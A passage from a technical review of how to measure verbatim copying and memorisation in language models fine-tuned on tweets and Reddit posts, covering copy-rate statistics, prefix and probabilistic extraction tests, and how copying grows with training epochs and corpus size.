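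In an invented case, somebody generates 1,000 posts and sets aside 1,000 human ones:

| | Generated posts | Held-out human posts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-post matches | 90 (9.0%) | 62 (6.2%) |
| Matches under ten tokens | 60 | 60 |
| Matches of ten tokens or more | 30 (3.0%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The headline rate of 9% is misleading, because two-thirds of the matches are short remarks that people repeat just as often. The evidence of copying is in the last row. Thirty matches in 1,000 outputs give an estimate of 3%, and the quick formula for a 95% interval is

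p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which gives 1.9% to 4.1%. The formula is unreliable for rare events, so Cooper and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works out from the exact binomial probabilities which true rates are compatible with the count. It gives 2.0% to 4.3% here, and 0.02% to 0.7% for the human posts. The intervals are far apart, so chance phrases are a poor explanation for the difference of 2.8 percentage points.

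Reports of a copying rate should also state the denominator. If 400 of 1,000 generated posts have fewer than ten tokens, 30 long copies are 3% of all posts but 5% of the posts with at least ten tokens.

If a search finds no copies in n outputs, the true copying rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, or 0.3% for 1,000 outputs. At that rate, a bot that posts 500 times a day would publish an average of 1.5 copies a day.

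These intervals assume that the outputs are independent. With ten outputs per prompt, however, one prompt that leads into a memorised post can produce ten copies. Barmina and colleagues handle this by resampling whole prompts, with all their outputs, 10,000 times and recording how much the copying rate varies. None of these intervals covers variation between training runs, because measuring that would require fine-tuning the model again.

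Human posts can also contain real copying. Aerni and colleagues compared chatbots with people writing on r/WritingPrompts, on r/explainlikeimfive and in IMDb film reviews. On all three, the typical person's text had no 50-character match with a large sample of the web, but the average share of matching text in film reviews was above 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised. Subreddit members also paste the same jokes and rants repeatedly. If a few matches raise the baseline, reading them takes a minute and usually explains why.

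### The prefix test

The copy rate describes what comes out of the model, but it cannot show whether the model has stored one particular post. The prefix test answers that question. The tester gives the model the opening of a training post and checks whether it produces the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give the standard definition. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token opening p followed directly by s, and

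greedy(p) = s

where greedy(p) is the text the model writes after p when it always takes the most probable next token. The result for a model is the share of tested strings that pass.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce 50-token endings, which average 127 characters. The average title in the r/Showerthoughts data is 81 characters long, so for posts the tester has to shorten both the opening given to the model and the ending it has to reproduce, for example by using a five-token opening and testing whatever follows. A longer opening makes the test more sensitive. In Carlini and colleagues' sample, which over-represented repeated strings, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the strings after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. But in a short post, each token added to the opening leaves one fewer to test.

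Short endings are also easier to guess. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter open model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. Given 50-token prompts, the model completed ten-token endings exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. For 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The one unseen passage behind the 0.04% turned out to be in the training data.

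A prefix test on posts needs a control, which can be held-out posts from the same community or the original base model. Carlini and colleagues made a similar comparison when they gave GPT-2 the same prompts as GPT-Neo, which had trained on the text the prompts came from. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 40% of the strings, while a GPT-2 model of similar size completed 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases. The base-model control is easy to run for a fine-tuned bot because the trainer already has the base model.

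Greedy decoding can also miss stored text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) illustrates this with a passage in which the correct token ranked second at one position, so the greedy output diverged from the original there. The remedy is to compute the probability p of the whole ending, and then the chance of producing it at least once in n tries:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

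Suppose a model is nearly certain of every token in an ending except one, where it gives the right word a probability of 0.3 and another word 0.6. Greedy decoding will never reproduce the ending, but ten sampled attempts have a 97% chance of doing so. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that earlier work counts a 50-token ending as extracted if its probability p is at least 0.001. The ten-token endings of posts need a much stricter limit. Cooper and colleagues used unseen passages to set the limit, and got 0.95 for ten-token endings and about 9 in a million for 50-token ones.

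The prefix test and free generation measure different parts of the same probability:

P(post) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

The prefix test supplies the opening of a post, so it measures only the last factor, the chance that the model finishes a post it has started. In the earlier example, each of the 10,000 stored posts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being started and a 95% chance of being finished, so the prefix test and the copy rate both come to about 95%. The two results can differ if a model has stored only 100 of the 10,000 posts but starts half its outputs with one of them. The prefix test then gives about 1%, while the copy rate is close to 50%. A model can also pass the prefix test on many posts but have a low copy rate because it rarely starts an output with the opening of any of them.

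### Copying with and without a prompt

Barmina and colleagues built PropMe, a framework for comparing the two kinds of measurement on the same models. They used three models whose complete training data is public: Comma, with 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further on a mixture of Danish and English text; and OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters. They checked DFM Decoder's outputs against both its Danish and English corpora, giving four model-corpus pairs.

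Each model wrote 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens in each of five settings, which differed in the prompt. The first prompt was only the token that marks the start of a document, and the second added one common word. The third setting used everyday sentences written by volunteers, and the fourth used sentences from sources that were close in subject to the training data but not part of it. The researchers first removed every sentence from these two sets that occurred in the training data. The fifth setting was a prefix test that used the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, excluding loops.

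| Model and corpus | No prompt | One common word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Training prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, English | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, English | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

In every row, the models copied far less when prompted with natural sentences than with training prefixes. With no prompt, Comma and OLMo 3 copied more than they did after a training prefix, and DFM Decoder copied about as much Danish. DFM Decoder copied less English without a prompt because it mostly wrote Danish.

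Much of the unprompted copying was repeated boilerplate. Software licences and code made up about half of the long matches the researchers inspected for Comma, and coding exercises and code made up 72 of the 100 they inspected for OLMo 3. Excluding outputs that looked like code reduced OLMo 3's unprompted copying rate from 41.4% to 8.7%, still above its rate after a training prefix, which fell to 6.3%. The other unprompted rates that had matched or exceeded the prefix test also remained above it. Comma also copied passages that occur only once in its corpus, in 6.6% of unprompted outputs and 5.1% of those that began with a training prefix.

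Short matches can also reverse a result, as they did in this experiment. When the researchers counted outputs that matched training text from start to finish, DFM Decoder seemed to copy more English after an everyday sentence (0.57%) than after a training prefix (0.37%). Most of the full matches after everyday sentences were short replies such as "Thank you!". When only matches of at least 50 tokens counted, the rate after everyday sentences fell to zero.

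A prefix test can undercount copying if it looks only for the original ending instead of searching the whole corpus. When prompted with a training prefix, the models continued with the next 50 tokens of the same document in 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, but 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs contained 50 tokens from somewhere in the corpus.

Social-media bots often generate posts with little or no prompting, the condition in which PropMe found the most copying. The r/SubSimulatorGPT2 program gave a model only the marker for a new submission to start a thread, and Buz and colleagues also prompted their models with a single marker. Chu and colleagues used instructions such as "What would you tweet?", but they assigned one of 20 such instructions to each training tweet at random, so the instruction gave the model no information about which tweet should follow. They later asked for tweets about 27 topics that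 rarely occurred in the cleaned training tweets, which probably reduced copying.

Bots like these can score low on a prefix test and still copy training text, because the model generates its own openings and is more likely to produce ones that were common in training. In PropMe, such openings led to licences and code. In a subreddit, they would more likely lead to recurring announcements, moderators' standard messages and jokes that members paste repeatedly. Replies may contain fewer copies than new submissions because they start from another person's comment, which resembles PropMe's natural sentences. A bot's owner should therefore measure replies and submissions separately.

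PropMe's numbers do not apply directly to bots, because none of the three models had been fine-tuned on posts. Fine-tuning repeats every post in every epoch, not just the boilerplate, so a fine-tuned model's unprompted copies could come from anywhere in the corpus.

### Copies from the base model and copies with changed words

A match shows that an output and a training post share the same words, but not that the model learned them during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues give the same warning about OLMoTrace. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so it may have stored famous quotations, song lyrics and old jokes before anyone fine-tuned it. If the model outputs one of those jokes and a subreddit's corpus also contains it, a search will count the output as a copy of the subreddit's post.

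Running the prefix test on both the fine-tuned and base models separates most of these cases. If only the fine-tuned model completes a post, that is good evidence that it memorised the post during fine-tuning. If both complete it, the base model had probably already memorised the text or could predict it. Free generation is a poor way to compare the models because the base model has never seen the markers and will not write posts when given one.

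A model can reproduce pretraining text that never appeared in the subreddit, and a search of the fine-tuning corpus alone will make that output look new. Detecting these copies requires searching the pretraining data as well. This is possible for GPT-Neo because Liu and colleagues indexed its training corpus, the Pile, and opened the index to public searches.

Text in the prompt creates false matches. If a reply quotes the comment above it and that comment is in the corpus, the reply will match even though the model has only copied its input. Aerni and colleagues subtract the longest string that an output shares with the prompt before they measure a match.

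Copies with a few changed words cause the largest undercount in exact searches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows how this happens in code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many files, so the true source no longer ranks first. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell well behind another method on snippets longer than 15. Changing a name or team in a joke breaks up a copied post in the same way.

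Near-copies of training text can also end up in the held-out set. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch and repeated an earlier experiment on text that a model has never seen word for word. The model still completed 74.4% of the test sequences exactly. Some researchers have taken such results as a sign that exact completion is weak evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen text can have near-duplicates in the training data, so the model may have stored it in a slightly different form.

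A held-out post that is a lightly edited version of a training post causes the same problem. It makes the baseline too high under a near-verbatim rule and the control score too high in a prefix test, and both errors make the model look more original than it is. Removing every near-duplicate from the held-out set would make the baseline too low, because members do repeat each other and the baseline is meant to count that. It is right to remove them for the prefix test, though, because its control has to be text the model never saw.

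None of these rules catches a joke that the model retells in entirely new words.

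## How copying grows with the number of epochs

Studies that track memorisation from epoch to epoch have mostly used news articles, question-and-answer datasets and invented documents, not tweets or Reddit posts. Most tested for copying by prompting the model with the start of a training text, so the copy rate in unprompted outputs could be higher or lower than the percentages they report.

### Up to eight epochs of fine-tuning

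Dean Slack and Noura Al Moubayed ran the experiments closest to an ordinary fine-tuning job. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, they trained eight open models, from the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, on at most 5,000 samples per dataset for up to eight epochs. Their eleven datasets included film-review sentences, pairs of questions from Quora, news articles, and instructions with answers. They trained with and without the task instruction in the input. The runs without instructions, which they call domain adaptation, are the better guide to training on posts alone.

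After each epoch, the test gave the model an opening of 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training sample and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 20 tokens exactly. Openings of fewer than 12 tokens often occur in more than one text, and openings of more than 20 would have excluded many of the shorter samples. The results were averaged over ten runs with different random starts and different openings. The opening and ending together are 32 to 40 tokens long, about the length of a longish tweet, so this test suits posts better than the 50-token endings common in pretraining research.

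Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before the model reached its best validation perplexity (the exponential of validation loss) and its best task score.

The plots of this effect for Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-12B show how many samples became memorised in each epoch, not the running total, so a falling line does not mean that the model has started to forget. If, for example, 6% of the samples became memorised in epoch 2, 9% in epoch 3, 4% in epoch 4 and 1% in epoch 5, the line would peak at epoch 3, but the total would rise from 6% after epoch 2 to 20% after epoch 5.

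Slack and Al Moubayed found high memorisation after only a few epochs. Without any countermeasure, the share of memorised samples was 12.2% for Pythia-2.8B, 18% for Llama 3 8B and 25.7% for Llama 3 70B, averaged over three opening lengths and three kinds of task. Instruction datasets gave the highest shares and question answering the lowest. Their proposed stopping rule and change to the loss both lowered these figures. They report one total per model and show the course over the epochs only in plots, so there are no published percentages for the increase in each epoch.

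These totals include any text the base model could complete before fine-tuning. Several of the datasets contain Wikipedia or news text that the models may have seen in pretraining, which would make the effect of fine-tuning look larger than it was. Greedy decoding can make the effect look smaller, because it can miss text the model has memorised.

Checkpoints chosen for the best validation perplexity had memorised substantially more than those chosen for the best task score, especially after instruction tuning. Someone training a bot has no task score, so they usually choose by validation loss.

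Slack and Al Moubayed found that models memorised some kinds of text earlier than others. In samples of 500 phrases from each of several categories, the models memorised large shares of the medical text and questions within the first two epochs and retained them. They memorised news, financial text and reviews least overall. The researchers suggest that repeated templates explain the difference. If so, r/AskReddit titles, which are all questions and often begin alike, may be among the kinds of social-media text that models memorise fastest.

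The number of layers being trained also affects when copying increases. In one comparison, all but the last few layers of Llama 3 8B were frozen. Training more layers gave fewer partial matches in the first few epochs but more in the later ones, so a two-epoch trial could favour the set-up that copies more after eight epochs.

### A control with invented documents

To rule out earlier exposure, researchers can train on text written after the model's pretraining. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write 15 documents about each. The documents are news articles, encyclopedia entries, company manuals, blog posts and 300 imitation social-media feeds of dozens of posts each. For the main test, they held out one document in each of the five styles for every event, leaving 1,000 for training.

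Researchers trained base versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on batches that were 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. At intervals, they gave each model a document without its last 50 tokens and checked whether it reproduced those tokens exactly. Before training, the models reproduced almost none of the endings. The share of training documents whose endings they reproduced rose with the number of epochs, and the strongest models eventually reproduced every ending.

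The rate on the held-out documents stayed near zero throughout. Each of those documents covers an event that the model had read about in ten other documents, so knowing the facts and the style was not enough to reproduce the wording. The rise on the training documents therefore comes almost entirely from memorising the text itself.

Validation loss fell at first and then rose. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted to study the period when training still helped on unseen documents, so they limited their later experiments to about 500 steps, which they described as well under five epochs. Each batch held 128 sequences, about six of them fiction, so one pass over 1,000 documents took roughly 156 steps and 500 steps covered about three passes.

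They also tried batches with 50% and 100% fiction, but dropped them because those runs appeared to produce pure verbatim memorisation, with no period of improvement on unseen documents. They report this in a footnote without figures, but it matters for bots because a person who fine-tunes on a subreddit normally uses 100% posts. Batches with 5% fiction put a lot of unrelated text between one exposure to a document and the next, which a run on posts alone does not.

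The models overfitted almost immediately when trained on about 66 structured fact sheets instead of the 1,000 documents. With six fictional texts per batch, a model had trained on each sheet about ten times after 100 steps, whereas a model training on the full documents had not yet finished its first pass.

### Sixty epochs from scratch

Two older studies trained models for sixty epochs, but started from random parameters. Ishihara and Takahashi (2024), in *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on one to two billion tokens from the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. They saved the model after 1, 5, 15, 30 and 60 epochs and tested each version on 1,000 of the training articles. They prompted it with the part of each article that non-subscribers can read and compared its output with the first sentence behind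 the paywall.

The researchers counted how many characters the model got right before its first error, and scored the whole output for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical.

| Epochs | Longest exact match (characters) | Average exact match (characters) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 48 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 48 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
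| 60 | 48 | 0.87 | 0.24 |

The averages are a weak measure of copying. Four general Japanese models, which other developers had trained on Wikipedia and web text, had average matches of 0.58 to 0.88 characters on the same articles, so most of the average is due to chance. The longest match is a better measure, because the general models never matched more than 19 characters.

The 48-character match comes from a stock-market report that valued bulk trades by large investors at about 6.5 billion yen. After 15, 30 and 60 epochs the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, but gave the value as 39.6, 41.2 and 34.4 billion yen. A test for whole-sentence matches would have missed all three. Ishihara and Takahashi report that the pattern occurs only once in the corpus, but market reports reuse their wording, and similar sentences with other sums would explain why only the number changed.

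Another test measured how well an outsider could use the model's probabilities to tell training articles from later ones. With 128 words of each article, the test ranked a training article above an unseen one 55% of the time after one epoch, 59% after five and 60% after sixty. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the increase came in the first five epochs.

Sixty passes produced much less copying in this model than eight did in the fine-tuning runs. The model was small for its corpus, with roughly ten tokens per parameter, and more than a billion tokens of other text separated one exposure from the next. Both conditions limit copying, and a fine-tuning run over a few thousand posts has neither.

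Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured something different, namely how much a model's predictions on a document depend on having trained on it:

memorisation of x = accuracy on x with x in training − accuracy on x without it

Accuracy here is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right. The study trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of 2.1 million documents. It could then use the same models for every document, comparing the accuracy of those that had seen it with the accuracy of those that had not.

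In RealNews, a collection of news articles, memorisation grew consistently with the number of epochs. The score rose at every check for about 59% of the documents, and no document's score fell by more than noise or early instability would explain. Only 0.5% of documents stayed below 0.1 throughout, but 85% never went above 0.2, a score equivalent to 20 extra correct guesses per 100 tokens. The main change late in training was a lengthening tail of high-scoring documents. The top of that tail consisted of text in capital letters, tables, lists and passages in several languages, so the first posts to show up as copies may well be the oddly formatted ones.

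After 60 epochs, the models' top guess was right for 47.6% of the tokens in the training articles and 31.1% in unseen ones. This accuracy does not directly measure copying. However, a model that misses about half the tokens will not reproduce a typical article verbatim, though it may reproduce a few that it predicts unusually well.

### A corpus the size of one account

In *Vectorizing Classical Tamil*, Gopinath and Sivanesan (2026) trained small models from scratch on a dataset comparable in size to one person's posts. It had 1,136 pairs of classical Tamil verses and prose commentaries, with another 126 pairs held out. One of the models was an encoder–decoder, in which one half of the network reads the verse and the other half writes the commentary. Over 20 epochs of verse-to-commentary training, its training loss fell from 5.78 to 1.86. Its held-out loss fell from 9.59 to a low of 9.42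 at epoch 4, then rose to 9.79 by epoch 20, so they went back to the epoch-4 version.

Even the best loss, 9.42, corresponds to an average probability of about 1 in 12,000 for each correct token, so the model could not write plausible commentary on a new verse at any epoch. Sixteen more epochs improved its fit to the training commentaries but worsened its predictions on new ones.

Gopinath and Sivanesan also read five commentaries that a model trained on about a thousand records had written for held-out verses. Four began with the same phrase, and the commentaries contained long exact phrases from the training corpus, often from commentary on unrelated verses. The model was stitching together fragments, so a rule that looks for the longest copied span would catch the copying, but a rule that matches whole posts would miss it. The researchers do not say which epoch produced these outputs,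 so the examples do not show when copying begins, and five are too few to estimate a copy rate.

### The shape of the curve

Together, these results suggest that the share of training strings a model can reproduce follows an S-shaped curve over epochs, starting near zero, climbing steeply, and then flattening. The climb is steep because a string's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Posts become reproducible at different times, short and formulaic ones first, so the curve for a corpus is a running count of the posts reproducible so far.

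The length of each stage varies widely between runs. In the fine-tuning runs on 5,000 samples, the slow start ended within the first few epochs. In the Nikkei run, the longest match was the same after five epochs as after one, had nearly doubled by epoch 15, and did not grow in the remaining 45 epochs.

The height of the plateau varies too. The strongest models in FictionalQA ended at 100% when prompted with nearly the whole document. Slack and Al Moubayed's models had memorised 12% to 26% of their samples when tested with openings of at most 20 tokens, though eight epochs may have been too few to reach a plateau. A prefix test with long prompts therefore gives a higher plateau than one with short prompts for the same model.

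### Two passes or sixty-four

Advice on how many epochs are safe differs by a factor of about thirty. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models and one 1.7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, with separate runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs for every combination of model and task. By eight epochs it had risen 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, and it rose faster in the smallest model.

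Even with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four epochs gave a higher loss than the better of one and two epochs in all twelve comparisons. For the same amount of training, replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fewer passes over 10,000 lowered validation loss every time, by 16% on average.

Kotha and Liang (2026) report a much higher limit in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They pretrained a 150-million-parameter model on general web text and fine-tuned it on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. In all three domains, they could repeat the fine-tuning data up to 64 times before validation loss began to rise. When they ran pretraining and fine-tuning as one continuous schedule, the limit was 32.

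| | O'Neill and colleagues | Kotha and Liang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Released models, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters | Own model, 150 million parameters |
| Fine-tuning corpus | 5,000 to 15,000 task examples | 4 million tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.001 for LoRA, about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning | Tuned separately for the fine-tuning stage |
| Updates per epoch | About 80 to 625 on 5,000 examples | About 1 |
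| Epochs at the limit | About 2 | 64 |
| Updates at the limit | About 160 to 1,250 | About 64 |
| Test for copied text | None | None |

The number of updates probably explains much of the gap. Kotha and Liang used batches of 1,024 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or up to 4.2 million tokens per batch. One batch held the entire fine-tuning corpus, so 64 repetitions took only 64 updates. O'Neill and colleagues used batches of 8 to 64 examples, so their models had received at least twice that many updates after two epochs.

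A model should store less of a particular text from one exposure in a very large batch than from one exposure in a small batch. Each update averages the gradients of all the sequences in the batch, so a sequence supplies an eighth of the average in a batch of eight and a thousandth in a batch of a thousand. In the larger batch, the average mostly reflects what the sequences have in common.

Hobbyists use small batches. At one sequence per step, 64 epochs over the r/AskReddit file would take about 25,000 updates. Kotha and Liang's limit does not justify a run like that.

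Their base model also had more left to learn. At the learning rate they chose for pretraining, its loss on web text was 4.12 after 1,000 steps, which corresponds to an average probability of about 1.6% per token. A model this weak can keep learning ordinary language from repeated passes over the new data long after a fluent 8-billion-parameter model would have learned everything general in the corpus. GPT-2 is somewhere between the two, so it is hard to say which limit is nearer for an old-style Reddit bot.

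The business tasks, by contrast, are unusually predictable. O'Neill and colleagues revised each example output until it passed an evaluation, which made the targets very consistent. In one eight-epoch run, validation loss was still only about 0.13, which corresponds to an average probability of 0.88 for each correct token of an unseen answer. Social-media posts are far less predictable, so validation loss on a subreddit may not start rising at the same epoch.

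### Overfitting and copying have different starting points

Both limits come from validation loss, and neither study looked for training text in the outputs. Explaining why the limits disagree would therefore not show how many epochs a model can be trained for without copying.

In the Nikkei run, the 48-character match was already present at epoch 15, before the lowest of three later validation losses. The loss was 3.33 at epoch 20, 3.30 at epoch 40 and 3.35 at epoch 60, so a trainer who stopped at the best of the three would have kept the epoch-40 model. Slack and Al Moubayed found the same order in fine-tuning, where many samples were memorised before validation perplexity was at its best.

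Overfitting can also begin long before widespread copying. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained began to lose accuracy on unseen text at about epoch 5, but at about epoch 60 they still correctly predicted fewer than half the tokens in their training articles. The two-epoch limit therefore does not mark the start of copying.

A standard formula for the value of repeated data helps to explain why the two come apart. As Kotha and Liang describe it, each further pass over n examples is worth a fixed fraction δ of the pass before. After k passes the data is worth

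n × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵏ⁻¹)

fresh examples, and however large k becomes, this never exceeds n ÷ (1 − δ). Suppose δ is 0.5 and the corpus has 10,000 posts. Two passes are worth 15,000 fresh posts, four are worth 18,750, and eight are worth about 19,900. Doubling the run from four epochs to eight adds the equivalent of about 1,200 new posts, but it doubles the number of exposures for every post in the corpus.

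The formula can overstate the benefit of long runs, because it allows that benefit to shrink but never to turn into harm. Validation loss eventually rose both in O'Neill and colleagues' runs and in Kotha and Liang's.

Reading samples is no substitute for testing for copying. O'Neill and colleagues had an automatic judge score the outputs for each task, and the scores held steady or improved through eight epochs while validation loss rose. Every training example had already passed the same evaluation, so reusing training answers where they fitted would not have lowered a model's score. Likewise, a person who judges a bot by whether its posts sound right would not mark it down for copying.

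Long runs did reduce the ability to follow general instructions. On one task, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed 73% of general test instructions after two epochs of full fine-tuning and 34% after eight. A bot that works from prompts such as "write a reply about this topic" could get worse at following them while its imitation of the community still seems to be improving.

### Where the measurements stop

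For pretrained models fine-tuned on a small corpus, the exact-match evidence is strongest for the first eight epochs. The sixty-epoch results come from models without pretraining, on corpora of hundreds of thousands of documents or more. Buz and colleagues reported duplicate counts for r/Showerthoughts only from finished models, so the counts give one uncertain data point and don't show how copying changes with the number of epochs.

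None of these experiments measured how often unprompted outputs copied training text after each epoch, which is what a bot's owner would most like to know. That rate could rise earlier or later than the rate in the prefix tests.

The gap in the evidence is widest for the long runs that hobbyists can start by accident, such as fifty passes over a file of r/AskReddit titles. In the fine-tuning experiment closest to that length, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained for twenty epochs but did not measure how often the model wrote out its training texts.

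## Corpus size, duplicate posts and model size

Training tools measure a run's length in steps, so the same run makes more passes over a small corpus than a large one and can reach fifty epochs by accident. These extra passes are the main reason a small corpus leads to more copying. Duplicate posts increase copying further because the model trains on them several times in every pass, and larger models memorise more of the same corpus. The evidence on corpus size comes from informal projects on tweets and Reddit posts. The evidence on duplicates and model size comes mostly from a controlled study in which the text closest to social media was chat logs.

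### Reports from projects on tweets and Reddit posts

*Hugging Tweets* is a tutorial on imitating a single Twitter account, published by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs. Twitter let programs download only an account's last 3,200 tweets. After the project removed retweets, links and short tweets such as "Thank you" and "Cool", 100 to 300 kilobytes remained, or roughly 25,000 to 75,000 tokens. In trials on several accounts, with a fifth of the tweets held out, the smallest GPT-2 was more likely to overfit after four epochs.

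Jones, Nurse and Li (2022), in *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?*, tested whether generated posts could fool software that identifies a text's author. They fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 separately for each of 100 Twitter users and 100 bloggers, on 50 to 250 posts per person. After reading samples, they cut the default 1,000 steps in Woolf's package gpt-2-simple to 500 to reduce overfitting, which makes a model more likely to duplicate its fine-tuning posts.

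Huang's *GPT2* describes a student project that trained the smallest GPT-2 on several thousand Reddit titles. Huang searched Google for many of the generated titles and found that a lot were direct copies of training titles. In *Generation-Distillation for Efficient Natural Language Understanding in Low-Data Settings*, Melas-Kyriazi, Han and Liang (2020) fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on small sets of text, including 1,000 examples from the question site Yahoo Answers. They stopped after one epoch because samples from longer runs showed significant memorisation.

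| Project | Model | Corpus | Epochs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-2 774M | 50 to 250 tweets | Not stated (500 steps) | Filters for copies, repeats and very short texts removed 10% to 15% of outputs |
| Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues | GPT-2 345M | 1,000 Yahoo Answers examples | 1 | Significant memorisation beyond one epoch |
| Weights & Biases | Smallest GPT-2 | Up to 3,200 tweets | 4 | Overfitting more likely after four epochs |
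| Huang | Smallest GPT-2 | Several thousand titles | "1000", probably steps | Many direct copies |
| Buz and colleagues | GPT-2 355M and GPT-Neo 2.7B | 411,189 titles | 5 | 13 and 162 duplicates per 10,000 outputs |
| Wald and Pfahler | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1.5 to 2.8 million post–comment pairs | 2 | Longer runs tended to ignore the prompt |

The projects disagree on a safe number of epochs, and the limit does not rise with corpus size. This is partly because each project used a different sign to decide when to stop. Weights & Biases watched validation loss, Wald and Pfahler noticed answers that ignored the prompt, and Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues read samples. Weights & Biases chose four epochs by comparing average validation loss across 15 accounts, and also preferred short runs because users are impatient. The best settings differed between accounts, so four epochs is a compromise and may be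 too many for some people's tweets.

None of the six projects reports a copy rate with a stated matching rule. Buz and colleagues come nearest, but their duplicates may be either copied training titles or repeated outputs. They also generated 5,000 Showerthoughts with ChatGPT, without fine-tuning it, and counted 6 duplicates (0.12%). The rate for their fine-tuned GPT-2 was almost the same, at 0.13%. If the duplicates are copied training titles, GPT-2 copied about as often as ChatGPT, and only GPT-Neo's rate was much higher, at 1.6%. If they are repeated outputs, the comparison means little, because ChatGPT generated about 100 at a time with its earlier outputs in context.

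No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to track the copy rate on social-media text from epoch to epoch, though controlled epoch curves exist for other text, such as the invented documents of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Some recent work on tweets uses models that outsiders can train only through a company's website. *When Detection Fails* (2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on pairs of a topic and a tweet, but the researchers could not see how OpenAI's service carried out the training. Researchers can still search such a model's outputs for copied tweets, but they cannot tell how many parameter updates produced them.

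### The same number of steps on different corpora

A run of 1,000 steps, with one 1,024-token sequence per step, covers 1,024,000 tokens. The table uses estimates of 30 tokens per tweet, including the markers around it, and four characters per token elsewhere. The last column applies if the script accumulates five sequences before each update.

| Corpus | Tokens | Epochs at one sequence per step | Epochs at five sequences per step |
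|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tweets | 90,000 | 11 | 57 |
| 411,189 r/Showerthoughts titles | 8.3 million | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 100-megabyte subreddit file | 25 million | 0.04 | 0.2 |

With the same setting, a model trains on each of the 3,000 tweets about 280 times as often as on each post in the subreddit file.

Woolf published a log of the smallest GPT-2 training for 1,000 steps on a diary of 100,058 tokens, about as much text as 3,300 tweets. The training loss fell from 3.42 at step 10 to 1.31 at step 200, 0.09 at step 500 and 0.05 at step 800. At one sequence per step, steps 200, 500 and 800 would end the second, fifth and eighth epochs. The log does not give the batch size, so the true number of epochs may be several times higher.

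A loss of 0.05 corresponds to an average probability of 0.95 for each correct token. At that loss, once the model had started a typical 30-token passage of the diary, it would finish the passage word for word about 22% of the time. At step 200 the figure was effectively zero.

The log also includes a running average of the loss, which lags well behind the current value. At step 500 the average was 1.06 while the current loss was 0.09. At step 800 the average was still falling, although the current loss had been almost flat for 200 steps. Someone who followed the usual advice to train until the average stops falling would have continued long after the model had fitted the text closely.

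Huang's "1000 epochs" may have been 1,000 training steps, judging by running times. Woolf's run took about 31 minutes for 800 steps on an Nvidia T4 graphics processor. Huang trained for an hour and a half on the same kind of processor, enough for a few thousand steps at that speed. A thousand epochs over several thousand titles would have taken days. If Huang ran 1,000 steps on, say, 3,000 titles of 25 tokens each, the model made about 14 passes over the titles, so the many copies are not surprising.

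Hobbyist advice about file size makes more sense as advice about the number of epochs. One set of instructions for Reddit bots recommends 6 to 10 megabytes of text for the smallest GPT-2 and warns of overfitting below 6. A thousand steps on a file that size would be 0.4 to 0.7 epochs. Another guide, for parody accounts on Twitter, recommends at least 1 megabyte, and suggests 200 to 500 steps if the model starts to output existing tweets. On 3,000 tweets, that is 2.3 to 5.7 epochs at one sequence per step, close to the four epochs that Weights & Biases chose.

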